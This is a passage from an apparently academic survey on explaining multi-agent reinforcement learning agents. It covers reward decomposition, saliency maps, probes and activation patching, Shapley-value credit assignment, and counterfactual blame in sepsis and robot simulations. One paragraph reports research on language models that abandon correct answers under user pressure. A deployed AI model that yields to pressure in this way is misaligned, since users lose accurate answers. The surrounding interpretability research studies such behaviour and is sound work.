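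## Can the reasons for a single action be read from the agent itself?

Value factorisation splits a team's value between agents, but training on the total leaves each agent's part undetermined. Reward decomposition splits one agent's value between the terms of its reward, such as a bonus for a capture and a penalty for a collision. The designer knows these terms and can give the agent a separate reward signal for each, so training can determine each term's part of the value.

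### One Q-function per reward term

The agent learns one Q-function for each term and takes the action with the highest sum. After each step, it updates the Q-function for term c using only that term's reward:

Q_c(s, a) ← Q_c(s, a) + α [ r_c + γ Q_c(s′, a*) − Q_c(s, a) ]

Here a* is the action with the highest sum in the next state, and the Q-functions must all use it. Suppose that in the next state, going left is worth 4 on one term and 0 on the other, while going right is worth 0 and 3. The agent will go left and collect 4. If each Q-function used its own best action instead, the sum would be 7, which neither action yields.

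Researchers first decomposed rewards to speed up learning. Juozapaitis and colleagues proposed in 2019 to explain a choice by comparing two actions term by term. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, give a worked example from the Atari game Gopher, where a farmer protects carrots from a burrowing gopher. The agent receives 0.8 for hitting the gopher and 0.15 for filling a hole. In one situation it moved left (LEFT) rather than moving left and pressing the fire button (LEFTFIRE):

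| Reward term | LEFT | LEFTFIRE | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting the gopher | 0.882 | 0.486 | 0.396 |
| Filling holes | 0.683 | 0.730 | −0.047 |
| Total | 1.565 | 1.216 | 0.349 |

The agent chose LEFT because it predicted more reward from hitting the gopher and only slightly less from filling holes. This explanation is faithful because the agent chose by comparing the sums of these predicted rewards for each action.

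With many reward terms, even this comparison can be hard to follow. Juozapaitis and colleagues also defined a minimal sufficient explanation, the smallest set of advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages. If the differences are 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, −0.4 and −0.05, the disadvantages add up to 0.45, so the advantage of 0.5 alone is enough. In Gopher, the smallest set contains only the gopher term.

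The numbers don't show the plan that Lu and colleagues suggest, in which the agent runs left so that it can strike upwards as the gopher emerges and earn a double reward. At the game's discount factor of 0.95, a difference of 0.396 could mean that an immediate hit is about 50 percentage points more likely, or that a certain hit comes about 13 steps sooner.

Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025) address this ambiguity in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* by also splitting the forecast by time. Their method learns a separate estimate of the expected reward at each future step, for the chosen action and for its alternatives. It has to stop at some horizon, which leaves out later rewards. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and γ is 0.95, the discounted sum of those later rewards can be as large as 1.54 with a horizon of 50 steps, but only 0.12 with a horizon of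 100.

These methods require training extra value functions. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by having a language model rewrite the reward code so that it returns each term separately. A simulator then plays out the agent's future and adds up the terms. This forecasts what will happen, which may differ from what the agent's value estimates predicted. If an agent goes left because it overestimates the reward there, an accurate simulation will not show the overestimate that caused the choice.

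### Shaping terms in the comparison

A designer can also give a shaping reward its own Q-function. If the shaping is potential-based, the correct value is minus the current state's potential, whatever the action:

Q_shaping(s, a) = −Φ(s)

The difference between any two actions is then −Φ(s) + Φ(s) = 0, and the shaping never appears as a reason.

Any other bonus can stay in the comparison. In the earlier example of an agent that kept returning to a checkpoint for its bonus, the Q-values of 5.26 and 5 gave no hint of the designer's mistake, but decomposing them reveals it:

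| | Task reward | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step onto the checkpoint | 0 | 5.26 | 5.26 |
| Take the exit | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Difference | −5 | 5.26 | 0.26 |

The agent goes to the checkpoint only because of the bonus. For potential-based shaping, a difference that isn't close to 0 is a sign that learning is unfinished or that the shaping breaks one of the theorem's conditions.

Shaping may still have influenced the decision when the difference is 0. The shaping terms would also cancel for the two hunters that a potential had drawn to the less valuable prey, so the comparison would not show why they hunt there.

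### Tests with people

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, ran an early test of whether decomposed values help people understand an agent. They recruited 124 people at Oregon State University, excluding computer science majors and anyone who had taken an AI course. Participants watched an agent control a tank in a simple strategy game. At each of 14 decisions, they predicted which object it would attack and then saw what it did.

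One group saw only the game. The other groups also saw bars showing each action's Q-value for six reward terms, saliency maps of what the agent responded to, or both. At the end, participants described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored their answers.

People who saw both kinds of explanation scored significantly higher than those who saw only the game (p = 0.005). Across all four groups, the bars clearly helped (p = 0.012), while the evidence for the saliency maps was weaker (p = 0.086). But no explanation consistently helped people predict the agent's next move, and at three of the decisions the group with both explanations did worst and the group with neither did best. Anderson and colleagues suspect that the extra information overwhelmed people.

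The bars also exposed a flaw in the agent. It predicted large penalties for damaging friendly units even when it was attacking an enemy, although it would choose to attack a friend only if it had no other option. This happened because its learning algorithm, SARSA, updates towards the value of the next action the agent actually takes, including random exploratory ones. The Q-values therefore reflected accidental attacks on friends, which stopped when exploration ended. Only eight participants noticed the problem, and all of them had seen the bars.

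In standard Q-learning, an agent's values don't reflect its own future exploration in this way, because the target uses the best next action, but they do reflect its teammates' exploration. The bars could therefore show an expected penalty for collisions that happened only because teammates were moving at random during training.

Later experiments also support the bars. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) asked people online to work out the priorities of several agents trained with different reward weights. After screening, the study with a driving simulation had 127 participants and the one with the game Ms. Pac-Man had 159. In both, people who saw the bars did better. For example, one driving agent received a reward of 8 for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. People who saw bars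 for randomly sampled situations ranked these priorities correctly 44% of the time, compared with 18% for people who saw videos of randomly sampled situations.

The Ms. Pac-Man agents also show why the reward function alone is a poor guide to an agent's priorities. Eating a normal pill earned a reward of 1, a power pill 5 and a ghost at least 20. Yet the agent trained on these rewards without extra weights gave the highest priority to normal pills, because the maze contains so many of them.

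Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the bars may have suited their task too well. Participants had to say which reward terms mattered most to an agent, and the bars show this almost directly. In the driving study, participants who saw the bars were right more often than the others but no more confident. Asking users how satisfied they are with an explanation is therefore a poor substitute for testing what they learned from it.

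### Decomposing a team's values

Both user studies involved single agents. *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Extended Reality Codec Adaptation* (Iturria-Rivera, Gaigalas and colleagues, 2024) applied reward decomposition to a team of three agents, which set the data rates of augmented reality, virtual reality and cloud gaming streams that shared a simulated 5G base station. The team reward had three terms: low delay, the share of data packets delivered, and a high data rate. For each term, the team received the score of its worst-off user.

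The researchers built decomposed versions of VDN, QMIX and QTRAN, a related algorithm that adds a correction when the agents' values don't sum to the team's value. Each agent had a Q-function for every reward term and chose the data rate whose Q-values had the highest sum.

Packet delivery had the highest average Q-value in all but one of the combinations of agent, algorithm and distance from the base station. Iturria-Rivera and colleagues conclude that it contributed most to the agents' decisions. But the size of a Q-value doesn't show how much packet delivery affected those decisions. If packet delivery is worth 50 whichever data rate an agent picks, it has a high Q-value but doesn't influence the choice.

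They also compared actions, using a new measure for settings that an agent can raise or lower. As written, the formula takes the highest Q-value on each term and subtracts the average for either the higher or the lower settings. The result can never be negative, because no average can exceed the highest value. For example, if the delay term favours a rate of 10 megabits per second and the data-rate term favours 30, the measure counts both terms as support for whichever rate the agent picks. The finding that no term ever counted against a chosen action therefore follows from the formula and is not evidence about the agents.

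Decomposition causes another problem in QMIX, because each reward term has its own mixing network. Suppose these networks multiply an agent's utility for low delay by 0.1 and its utility for packet delivery by 4. One data rate has utilities of 10 for delay and 0 for delivery, and another has 0 and 1. The agent picks the first because its utilities sum to 10 rather than 1, but the first adds 1 to the team's value while the second adds 4. QMIX's guarantee that individual greedy actions form the best joint action holds within each term, but not for the sum of the terms. VDN avoids the problem because it adds all the utilities with equal weight.

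The shaping in this experiment is also hard to separate out, because the researchers added it inside each of the three terms. They computed it with a discount factor of 1, although the agents learned with 0.99. As in the factory experiment by Ritz and colleagues, this mismatch keeps the shaping from cancelling completely. In a comparison of two actions, what remains of the shaping would look like an advantage in delay or packet delivery.

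The best decomposed algorithm reduced packet loss by 68% on average and delay by 33%, compared with a simple threshold-based controller. The results don't include ordinary VDN, QMIX or QTRAN, so they don't show whether the decomposition helped or hurt.

Even a correct decomposition doesn't explain the individual estimates. In the earlier hunting example, approaching a prey was worth 0.89 when the partner came along 90% of the time. This value decomposes into 0.90 for captures and −0.01 for failed attempts. If the partner comes along only 20% of the time, the correct values are 0.20 and −0.08. "It approached because it expected a capture" would be a faithful explanation, but it omits the partner's behavior, which made a capture likely.

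### Saliency maps

Reward decomposition shows what an agent expects to gain, but not which parts of its observation led to that expectation. A saliency map is meant to show this by highlighting the parts of an image that most affect the network's output.

A gradient map uses the derivative of the output with respect to each pixel, which measures how much the output would change if that pixel changed very slightly. A perturbation map measures the effect of a larger change. The researcher blurs one region of the image, runs the network again and records the difference:

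saliency of a region = | Q(original image, a) − Q(image with the region blurred, a) |

Repeating this for every region produces the map. In an object-based version, the researcher covers a whole object with the background colour. These edited images may never occur in the game, so the network's response to them can be unreliable.

A region can also be bright on the map without affecting the choice. Suppose an agent has Q-values of 4.10 for left, 4.05 for up and 1.20 for right, and blurring a region lowers all three by 1. The region will look important, but the agent will still go left. To explain why the agent went left rather than up, the map has to show how blurring each region changes the difference between those two values.

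Potential-based shaping makes this problem worse because it subtracts Φ(s) from every Q-value. If the potential depends on the distance to a goal, a saliency map can highlight anything in the image that indicates the distance, even where it has no effect on which action is best.

*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) identified 46 claims about game-playing agents, across 11 papers, that relied on saliency maps as evidence. Only three came with additional or more direct evidence.

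They then tested three such claims using versions of two Atari games whose state they could edit, so the edited images were ones the game could produce. The agents played alone and used an actor-critic algorithm rather than Q-learning.

The first claim concerned Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. Saliency maps often light up around a gap in the wall, which fits the popular idea that agents learn to aim at these tunnels. Atrey and colleagues tested this by moving the wall sideways. If the agent had learned to aim at tunnels in general, the bright area should have followed the tunnel, but it became fainter when the wall moved left and stronger when the wall moved right. Moving the ball and paddle as well didn't restore the original pattern.

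In the maze game Amidar, saliency maps often highlighted the score display as strongly as the player's own character. Atrey and colleagues fixed the score at one value, made it count down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. These changes reduced the agent's reward by different amounts, usually because the agent died earlier, but the saliency of the score followed almost the same pattern each time. The agent's behaviour did depend on the score, but the maps didn't show how.

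The third claim was that the agent watches for nearby enemies in Amidar, because enemies seemed to become more salient as they came closer. Over 1,000 frames, saliency had no consistent relationship with distance, and moving the enemies closer or further away had almost no effect.

The mistake was to infer from a bright area what the agent had learned or was trying to do. The maps may still have correctly shown which pixels affected the output. Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to suggest hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses by changing the game.

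Such tests are still needed when the maps are combined with reward decomposition. When Lu and colleagues made a separate map for each reward term in Gopher, the one for filling holes highlighted the scoreboard. They call this an error because the score changes as a result of the reward rather than causing it. But the network may have been using the scoreboard, as the Amidar agent did. The map alone can't show whether the error is in the map or in the agent.

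Lu and colleagues also trained masks to keep only the parts of the image relevant to each reward term, and measured how often the agent chose the same action from the masked image as from the full one. The choices matched in 85% of cases in Gopher but only 66% in Ms. Pac-Man, where the highlighted parts were not enough to reproduce the decision about a third of the time. A less selective version reached 88% in Ms. Pac-Man, but its masks kept about 93% of the image, so they reveal very little about which parts mattered to the decision.

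*MAGIC-MASK* (Maliha and Hougen, 2025) extends perturbation to several agents by changing their actions instead of their observations. Each agent has a second network that determines when to replace its action with a random one. If a random action greatly reduces the reward, the original decision was important. The method can therefore help find the moments that mattered, which the next section covers, but it doesn't explain why the agent preferred one action to another then.

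Other agents can also influence a choice without appearing on a saliency map. If a hunter's partner is outside its field of view, the map cannot highlight the partner. The partner may still be the reason the hunter's Q-value for approaching prey is high.

### Inside the network

Saliency maps relate a network's inputs to its outputs. Mechanistic interpretability studies what happens in between, using the network's activations, the numbers its internal units produce for a given input.

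The simplest tool is a linear probe, a small classifier trained to predict some fact from the network's activations, such as whether a teammate is nearby. If it succeeds, the information is present in the network, but the network may not use it when choosing an action. Foerster and colleagues did something similar with the StarCraft agents described earlier, predicting the exploration rate from a recurrent network's internal state.

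Activation patching tests whether the network uses the information. *Not Just RLHF* (2026) applies it to language models that abandon correct answers under pressure. The paper describes running a model once normally and once under pressure, then copying one layer's activations from the normal run into the pressured run. The change in the probability of the correct answer shows how much the pressure had already altered the model's processing by that layer.

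The same test could work on a hunter with a recurrent network. Suppose its current observation is the same in two runs, but it last saw its partner nearby in the first and far away in the second. Its Q-value for approaching the prey is 0.89 in the first run and 0.12 in the second. A researcher could copy the activations of a few memory units from the second run into the first. If the Q-value dropped to nearly 0.12, those units would carry most of the remembered information about its partner that the hunter uses in this decision.

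Networks can store more features than they have units, so a single unit may respond to several unrelated things, and it is often hard to tell what it represents. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations as a combination of features. It has many more features than the original network has units, but only a few are active at once. Ideally, each feature has a recognisable meaning, such as "partner approaching". *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, stresses that such a label is useful only if an intervention confirms the feature's causal role.

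There is still little evidence of what these tools can do for multi-agent Q-learners. *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Poupart, Beynier and Maudet, 2025) argues for using them, but mostly proposes experiments rather than reporting results. It cites successes elsewhere, such as probes that found learned concepts in the chess program AlphaZero. The multi-agent work it cites mainly measures each agent's contribution, compares the agents' policies or replaces them with simpler ones.

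Their proposals include using probes to follow what each agent learns during training, editing activations to make agents more cooperative, and comparing the internal representations of agents that have developed their own signals. They also suggest using the weights of QMIX's mixing network to identify teams of agents with similar roles. This last proposal calls for caution, because in the previous section's shuffling experiment QMIX won about as often when its mixing network could not tell the agents apart.

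Poupart and colleagues acknowledge the more basic difficulty that nobody has a set of correct explanations to check results against. Small multi-agent tasks could help. For example, researchers could control whether the partner's position matters in a game, then check whether a method detects the difference.

Much of the newer work studies agents built on language models. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies sparse autoencoders to language models trained to play the negotiation game Diplomacy. This is a multi-agent setting, but the agents produce text that researchers can read, which a Q-network choosing between "left" and "up" does not.

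*Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) uses a method that may be easier to transfer. It studies robot policies that take images and instructions as input, and scores each feature by how well it matches events in the robot's recorded behaviour. For a team of hunters, such events could be a capture, a collision or a partner turning away. A match would not show that the feature caused the action, so researchers would have to change the feature and see whether the Q-values changed.

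Even a complete account of a hunter's network would explain only how it turns observations into Q-values, not why it learned a Q-value of 0.89 for approaching a prey with the partner nearby. To find that out, researchers would have to train some hunters with reliable partners and others with unreliable ones, then compare the resulting networks.

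## Which agent and which decision caused the outcome?

Knowing why a hunter went left is not enough to determine which agent caused the prey to escape, because the outcome also depended on the partner, the prey and chance. Determining that requires an attribution, a statement made afterwards of how much an agent or a decision contributed to an outcome.

The simplest way to measure a hunter's contribution is to take it out of the hunt and see how much reward the team loses. This removal score makes the same comparison as the difference rewards described earlier, but after training. It therefore has the same flaw, which is that the hunters' scores may not add up to the team's reward. When catching a prey worth 10 takes two hunters, each scores 10, for a total of 20. If either hunter could have caught the prey alone, removing one loses nothing, so both score 0 even though the team earned 10.

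### The Shapley value

In 1953, the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule that avoids both problems. If the agents join the team one at a time, the amount each one adds can depend on the order. An agent's Shapley value, which is the credit it receives, is the average of the amounts it adds over all possible orders. In the hunt that takes two, the first hunter to join adds 0 and the second adds 10. In the other hunt, these amounts are reversed. Each hunter comes first in half of the orders, so each gets 5 in both hunts.

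For a team N of n agents, the Shapley value of agent i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S that doesn't include agent i, |S| is the number of agents in S, and v(S) is the result S achieves by itself. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S join before agent i.

In the earlier example, three robots collect 10 items. Robot A collects 4, and B and C both cover the shelf that holds the other 6. B adds 6 when it joins an empty team (weight 1/3) or joins A alone (weight 1/6), and adds nothing if C is already there. Its Shapley value is 6 × 1/3 + 6 × 1/6 = 3. C also gets 3 and A gets 4, for a total of 10. The difference rewards were 4 for A and 0 for both B and C.

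The shares always add up to the team's result, provided that an empty team gets 0. Agents that add the same amount to every group get equal shares, and an agent that never adds anything gets 0. An agent's share depends only on the amounts it adds to each group, and never falls when those amounts rise. Young proved in 1985 that no other rule meets all these conditions.

However, each hunter's Shapley value is 5 in both hunts, whether or not the team could have succeeded without it. That may be enough for dividing credit, but deciding whether the team can manage without A requires the removal score.

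The Shapley value also takes a lot of computation. With 20 agents there are 2²⁰ groups, or about a million, and if the game involves chance, each group has to play many episodes. Researchers usually estimate the value by Monte Carlo sampling. They draw a random group, run one episode with agent i and one without, record the difference in reward, and average over M draws. This takes two episodes per draw, or 2M per agent, however many groups exist.

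### Choosing a stand-in

*Collective eXplainable AI* (Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2021) applied this shortcut to two games. In the first, three predators chase a faster prey. In the second, Harvest, six agents pick apples from trees that stop producing once stripped bare. All the agents used actor-critic methods rather than Q-learning, but the calculation needs only their actions and the team's reward. For five agents and M = 1,000, the calculation took about ten hours on a six-core desktop processor.

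When the predators had equal speeds, the estimates differed from the exact Shapley values by 5% on average. When their speeds were 0.2, 0.8 and 2.0, ranking them by Shapley value gave the same order as ranking them by how often each caught the prey. This agreement is only a partial check, because a predator that drives the prey towards a teammate contributes without making the catch.

The result from Harvest is more convincing because the researchers tested it by removing an agent. One of the six agents had a Shapley value close to 0. In recordings, it wandered without picking apples and sometimes ran into the edge of the map. Without this agent, the team's reward stayed at about 450 and the other agents' shares hardly changed. The researchers suggest that training only five agents could be enough, though they did not train such a team.

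A simulator usually can't remove the agents left out of each group in the calculation, so something has to act in their place. Heuillet and colleagues tried three stand-ins: an agent that does nothing (a "no-op"), one that acts at random, and one that borrows the action of a randomly chosen teammate. The agents compared with each other similarly under all three, but the sizes of their shares differed greatly. In Harvest, the no-op and borrowed-action values differed by an average of 73.1, which is almost a typical agent's whole share, since six agents earning 450 average 75 each.

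Heuillet and colleagues recommend the no-op as the most faithful stand-in. They argue that agents moving at random interfere with the game, for example by stripping trees, and that this lowers the Shapley values. But exact Shapley values add up to the full team's result minus the result of a team of only stand-ins. The full team's result is the same whichever stand-in is used, so if random stand-ins lower the total, a team of them must have earned more than a team standing still, perhaps by running into apples.

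The stand-in is better understood as a baseline. A no-op stand-in measures what an agent adds compared with an idle agent, and a random stand-in measures what it adds compared with an untrained agent. Neither measures the agent's true contribution, so attributions should be reported with the stand-in used.

An agent that does nothing can still affect the outcome, so deciding how to represent a missing agent can take some thought. In *Rollout-based Shapley Values for Explainable Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ruggeri, Emanuelsson and colleagues studied three agents that tilt the antennas of a mobile phone mast. An antenna that keeps its tilt goes on broadcasting, so they represented a missing agent by cutting its antenna's power to 0 watts, which no action available to the agent could do.

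Heuillet and colleagues state that their method can't explain a single episode or a specific action. It averages over many episodes, and two episodes can differ by chance as well as because of the agent's absence. Ruggeri and colleagues partly remove this limitation by replaying the situation of interest in pairs, with and without the agent, using the same random seed for both replays. This gives a score for that situation.

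In a predator game where exact Shapley values could be calculated, the estimates were much closer to those values than the ones an algorithm called SQDDPG had learned during training. SQDDPG's values were barely better than random numbers. The game was deterministic, so the test couldn't show how well matching the seeds works when chance plays a part. The result is also still a score for everything the agent does from that moment on, rather than for one action.

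### Cheaper scores for each agent

Mahjoub, de Kock and colleagues (2023), in *Efficiently Quantifying Individual Agent Importance in Cooperative MARL*, return to the removal score because it takes much less computation. At every time step, they copy the environment once per agent. In each copy, one agent does nothing while the rest act normally, and the drop in reward is that agent's score for the step. An agent's average score over all steps is its "agent importance". The computation grows in proportion to the number of agents, whereas an exact Shapley calculation with 20 agents took about two hours for a single step.

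They tested agent importance on algorithms including independent Q-learning, VDN and QMIX. The tasks were a simulated warehouse and a foraging game in which agents of different strengths collect food, sometimes together. Both tasks record individual rewards that the learners never see, and these were used to check the scores. For four VDN agents in each task, agent importance correlated at 0.98 or higher with both the Shapley values and the individual rewards. Shapley values ranked the agents somewhat more reliably.

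The tasks probably explain part of this good agreement. Each copy of the environment runs for only one step, so the score includes only immediate reward. That works when an agent earns its reward at the moment it picks up food or delivers a shelf. But a hunter that spends ten steps driving prey towards its partner would score 0 for those steps if the reward came only with the capture. If either hunter could make the capture alone, both would also score 0 for the capture.

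In one of their own examples, a StarCraft-style battle, the best strategy requires some marines to die early. Dead marines can't add to the reward in later steps, so their average importance is low even though the plan depends on them. The agent that lured enemies away in the NA²Q experiment had low contributions for much the same reason.

The measure can still help diagnose a team. Mahjoub and colleagues compared foraging agents that shared a network with agents that had separate ones. With separate networks, a few agents dominated the contributions, especially under independent Q-learning and VDN, and the teams did worse. The comparison shows only one training run, and it doesn't establish whether the uneven contributions caused the poor results or the other way round.

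In *Understanding Individual Agent Importance in Multi-Agent System via Counterfactual Reasoning*, Chen, Wang and colleagues account for delayed effects with a method called EMAI. They train a second team of "masking agents", one for each original agent. At every step, each masking agent decides whether to replace its original agent's action with a random one. The masking team learns to replace as many actions as possible while keeping the total reward close to its original level, so it tends not to replace the actions of important agents. An agent is rated more important at a given step when its masking agent is less likely to replace its action.

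To test EMAI, Chen and colleagues randomised the action of whichever agent it ranked as most important at each step. They divided the resulting change in reward by the change when the agent was picked at random. A ratio of 1 means the ranking is no better than guessing. EMAI scored between 1.22 and 4.34 on seven tasks and beat three other methods on all of them.

One of those methods ranked agents by the individual values that a factorised team had learned, as in QMIX. On a StarCraft map with 27 marines, it scored 0.94, slightly worse than guessing, while EMAI scored 1.60. This is direct evidence that an agent's part of a factorised value can be a poor measure of its importance.

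The test somewhat favours EMAI, because EMAI's masking agents were trained with the same kind of random replacement that the test uses. Two other experiments depend less on that training. In one, Chen and colleagues added noise to the observations of the agent chosen by each method's ranking. Using EMAI's ranking reduced performance the most on every task. On a map with eight marines, for example, the team's reward fell by 1.43, compared with 0.41 to 0.53 for the other methods. In the other experiment, they replaced the chosen agent's action with one recorded in a similar situation during a successful episode, and EMAI's ranking led to the largest improvements.

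After watching replays, 75% of 36 participants found EMAI's choices closest to human intuition. This suggests the explanations are convincing, but the evidence that they are faithful comes from the interventions.

Every score in this family depends on how the other agents respond to a stand-in. If an agent never trained beside a teammate that stood still for a hundred steps, its Q-values in that situation are mostly guesses. The score then reflects both the loss of one agent and the mistakes the others make in an unfamiliar situation. An idle agent can also get in its teammates' way, as Mahjoub and colleagues point out. Training the team with occasional absences would make such situations familiar, but it would also change the policies that need explaining. It is more practical to use several stand-ins and trust only the conclusions that hold for all of them, or to replace one action rather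 than an entire agent. Agents that explored during training have at least encountered teammates that made a single odd move.

### Changing one decision

To find out whether one decision caused an outcome, a researcher has to compare the recorded episode with one in which only that decision is different and the chance events stay the same. Suppose a hunter went left and the prey escaped. If the researcher replays the hunt with the hunter going up and lets the prey move at random again, a capture might be due to the hunter's new move or to different random moves by the prey.

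A researcher can use a structural causal model to estimate what would have happened if one agent had acted differently. The model describes every action and every new state as the result of what came before plus a random draw. The researcher works out which draws are compatible with the recorded episode, changes the one action, and recalculates everything that follows with the same draws. If several sets of draws fit the record, the researcher repeats the calculation and averages the results. The total counterfactual effect of the change is the average outcome minus the recorded one.

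In a team, part of this effect comes from how other agents react. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Agent-Specific Effects*, illustrate this with a simulated patient who has sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An AI recommends treatments, and a clinician can override them. A different recommendation might have saved the patient because it was a better treatment, or because it was so bad that the clinician would have stepped in, and the total effect would be large either way.

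The researchers isolate the clinician's contribution with a third version of events, in which the AI takes its original actions but the clinician acts as they would have after the different recommendation. Any change in the outcome must then have passed through the clinician. With trust in the AI set at 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, the researchers looked at changes to the AI's actions that had a total effect of at least 0.8. In nearly 40% of these cases, the effect that passed through the clinician alone was above 0.75. This effect fell to 0 when the clinician accepted every recommendation.

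A follow-up, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, divides up the whole effect. In its main example the treatment fails. At step 10 the clinician accepted the AI's advice to use mechanical ventilation, and the researchers estimate that overriding it in favour of drugs that raise blood pressure would have led to success with a probability of 82%. They split this effect as follows:

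1. Keep the original treatment at step 10, but let the AI and the clinician act from then on as they would have done after the override. This raises the probability of success from 0 to about 37.4%, which is the part that passes through the agents' responses.
2. Subtract this from the total. The remaining 44.6 percentage points pass through the patient's condition.

They then use Shapley values to divide the agents' part between the AI and the clinician. They define a group's result as the effect when only its members respond and everyone else repeats their recorded actions. Shapley values are useful here because the AI's and the clinician's separate effects don't add up to their joint effect. Across the 8,728 changes they examined, the sum of the separate effects differed from the joint effect by as much as 95%.

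Those changes came from 600 failed treatments, an average of more than 14 per failure, and each change had a total effect of at least 0.8. There is therefore often no single decision that caused the outcome. For a patient who died, "success" in these experiments means only surviving that particular step, not recovering.

### Two robots and a planner

The follow-up paper's other experiment involves deep Q-learners. Two robots, A1 and A2, carry objects across a grid, following instructions from a language model called the Planner. Coloured corridors impose random penalties, which are much smaller for a robot that carries an object of the same colour. In the recorded episode, both robots delivered pink objects and the total reward was 183.2. The researchers then made A2 disobey and pick up a green object. In response, the Planner sent A2 to the green delivery point along a different route.

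The effect has two parts, because A2 takes a new route and the environment charges it different penalties. The published rewards, without discounting, give these average changes in the total:

| | Penalties as if carrying pink | Penalties as if carrying green |
|---|---|---|
| Original route | 0 | −180 |
| New route | −89 | +31 |

The full change is worth +31, but whether the agents or the environment seem to have helped depends on the order of the changes. The paper's formula changes the agents' actions first, so −89 passes through the agents and the remaining +120 through the environment. It would be equally valid to change the penalties first, in which case −180 would pass through the environment and +211 through the agents.

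This happens because the green route is useful only with a green object, just as one hunter is useless in a hunt that takes two. Averaging over the two orders, as the Shapley value does, would give 61 for the agents and −30 for the environment. The split of 37.4 and 44.6 in the sepsis example also depends on the order, so anyone quoting such figures should state the order used.

Triantafyllou and colleagues attribute all of the agents' part of the effect to A2. A1 gets 0 because it did not react to the change. The Planner reacted by issuing a new instruction, but it also gets 0 because it can't move anything itself. In a second version, the researchers changed the Planner's instruction instead of A2's action. The robots did the same things and the total effect was the same, but now all of it passed through A2's response and none directly through the environment. The attribution therefore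 depends on which decision in the chain of command the researchers change.

The paper also divides the environment's share among moments, according to how much knowing the chance events at each moment would reduce uncertainty about the effect. In the sepsis example, nearly all of the environment's share goes to the patient's condition at step 13. This shows when chance mattered, which is not always at the moments with the largest effect. The four penalty cells on A2's new route have the same average penalty, but the earlier ones get larger shares because their penalties vary more.

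### Can anyone know what would have happened?

These calculations need a causal model, and data alone can't always determine which model is right. Suppose a hunter catches its prey half the time whether it goes left or up, and on one occasion it goes left and fails. Perhaps the prey was alert that day and would have escaped either way, or perhaps it always dodges one way or the other and going up would have caught it. Both models predict a 50% success rate for each move, so observing more hunts wouldn't show which is right.

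Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that agent-specific effects have this problem in general, and note that experiments with deliberately changed actions would not solve it. They avoid it by assuming noise monotonicity, which means that the possible outcomes have a fixed order and a higher random draw never leads to a lower outcome, whatever the agents do. In the example, a draw bad enough to make left fail would also have made up fail, so only the alert prey satisfies the assumption. The assumption is convenient because it is compatible with any set of outcome probabilities, but for the same reason those probabilities can't confirm it.

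In a test game where six agents try to spread out evenly and the correct answers are known, some wrong assumptions about the order led to large errors. In the sepsis simulator, where the true causal model was unknown, five other randomly chosen orders gave similar average patterns. That is reassuring about the averages, but the estimate for an individual patient could still be wrong.

In a simulator, a researcher can save the random numbers and rerun the program to find out what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. This answers the question for the simulator, but not for the real hospital or warehouse it imitates. Another program could produce the same probabilities but use its random numbers differently, and give a different answer for a particular episode.

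Without a simulator, researchers can report a range instead of a single number, which the follow-up paper suggests for future work. In the hunting example the range is useless, because the probability that going up would have worked could be anything from 0 to 1. But a range can be informative when one action is clearly better. If going up succeeds 90% of the time and going left succeeds only 50% of the time, then after a failure on the left, the probability that going up would have worked is between 0.8 and 1 in every possible model.

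### Cause and blame

Even a correct causal share doesn't measure blame. Triantafyllou and colleagues describe how methods for assigning blame typically work. The first step is to identify the actions that, if different, would probably have prevented the failure. The second is to judge how far each agent could or should have foreseen this, which depends on what the agent knew and on what others were entitled to expect of it.

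In the sepsis example, one might expect the clinician to foresee how a treatment would affect the patient, but not how an unfamiliar version of the AI would respond. The researchers suggest that the clinician should then bear 73.5% of the blame for the decision, which excludes the 26.5% of the effect that passed through the AI's responses. These percentages come from the replays, but people have to decide what the clinician should have known. If the hospital had trained the clinician on that version of the AI, the causal effect would be the same, but the clinician could bear more of the blame.

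When a Q-learning agent acts, the only information it has about the situation is its observation and any history it stores. A replay might show that a hunter lost the prey by going left because its partner, which the hunter couldn't see, was too far away to help. Replacing the hunter's policy with another that has the same limited view might not prevent this, but giving the hunter a wider view could.

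These methods also assign shares only to the agents and events in the episode. If a hunter trails its prey instead of catching it because it gets a bonus for staying close, replaying the episode with different actions would show that the hunter's actions caused the failure. But the designer who added the bonus would get no share, because they took no action during the hunt.

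## Can a summary or a simpler policy stand in for the learned one?

Attribution concerns a single outcome, while saliency maps and reward decomposition concern a single choice. Someone deciding whether to use a team of robots usually wants to know what the team does in general. Researchers have tried to answer this by recording many episodes and describing what happened in them, or by training a simpler policy, such as a small decision tree, to act like the original and then reading that instead.

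### Describing recorded episodes

*Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2022) summarises teams that follow a centralised policy, which chooses every agent's action from the state of the whole team. In the paper's main example, a drone and two ground robots have to rescue a victim, remove an obstacle and put out a fire. Rescuing the victim requires the drone and one ground robot, and removing the obstacle requires both ground robots.

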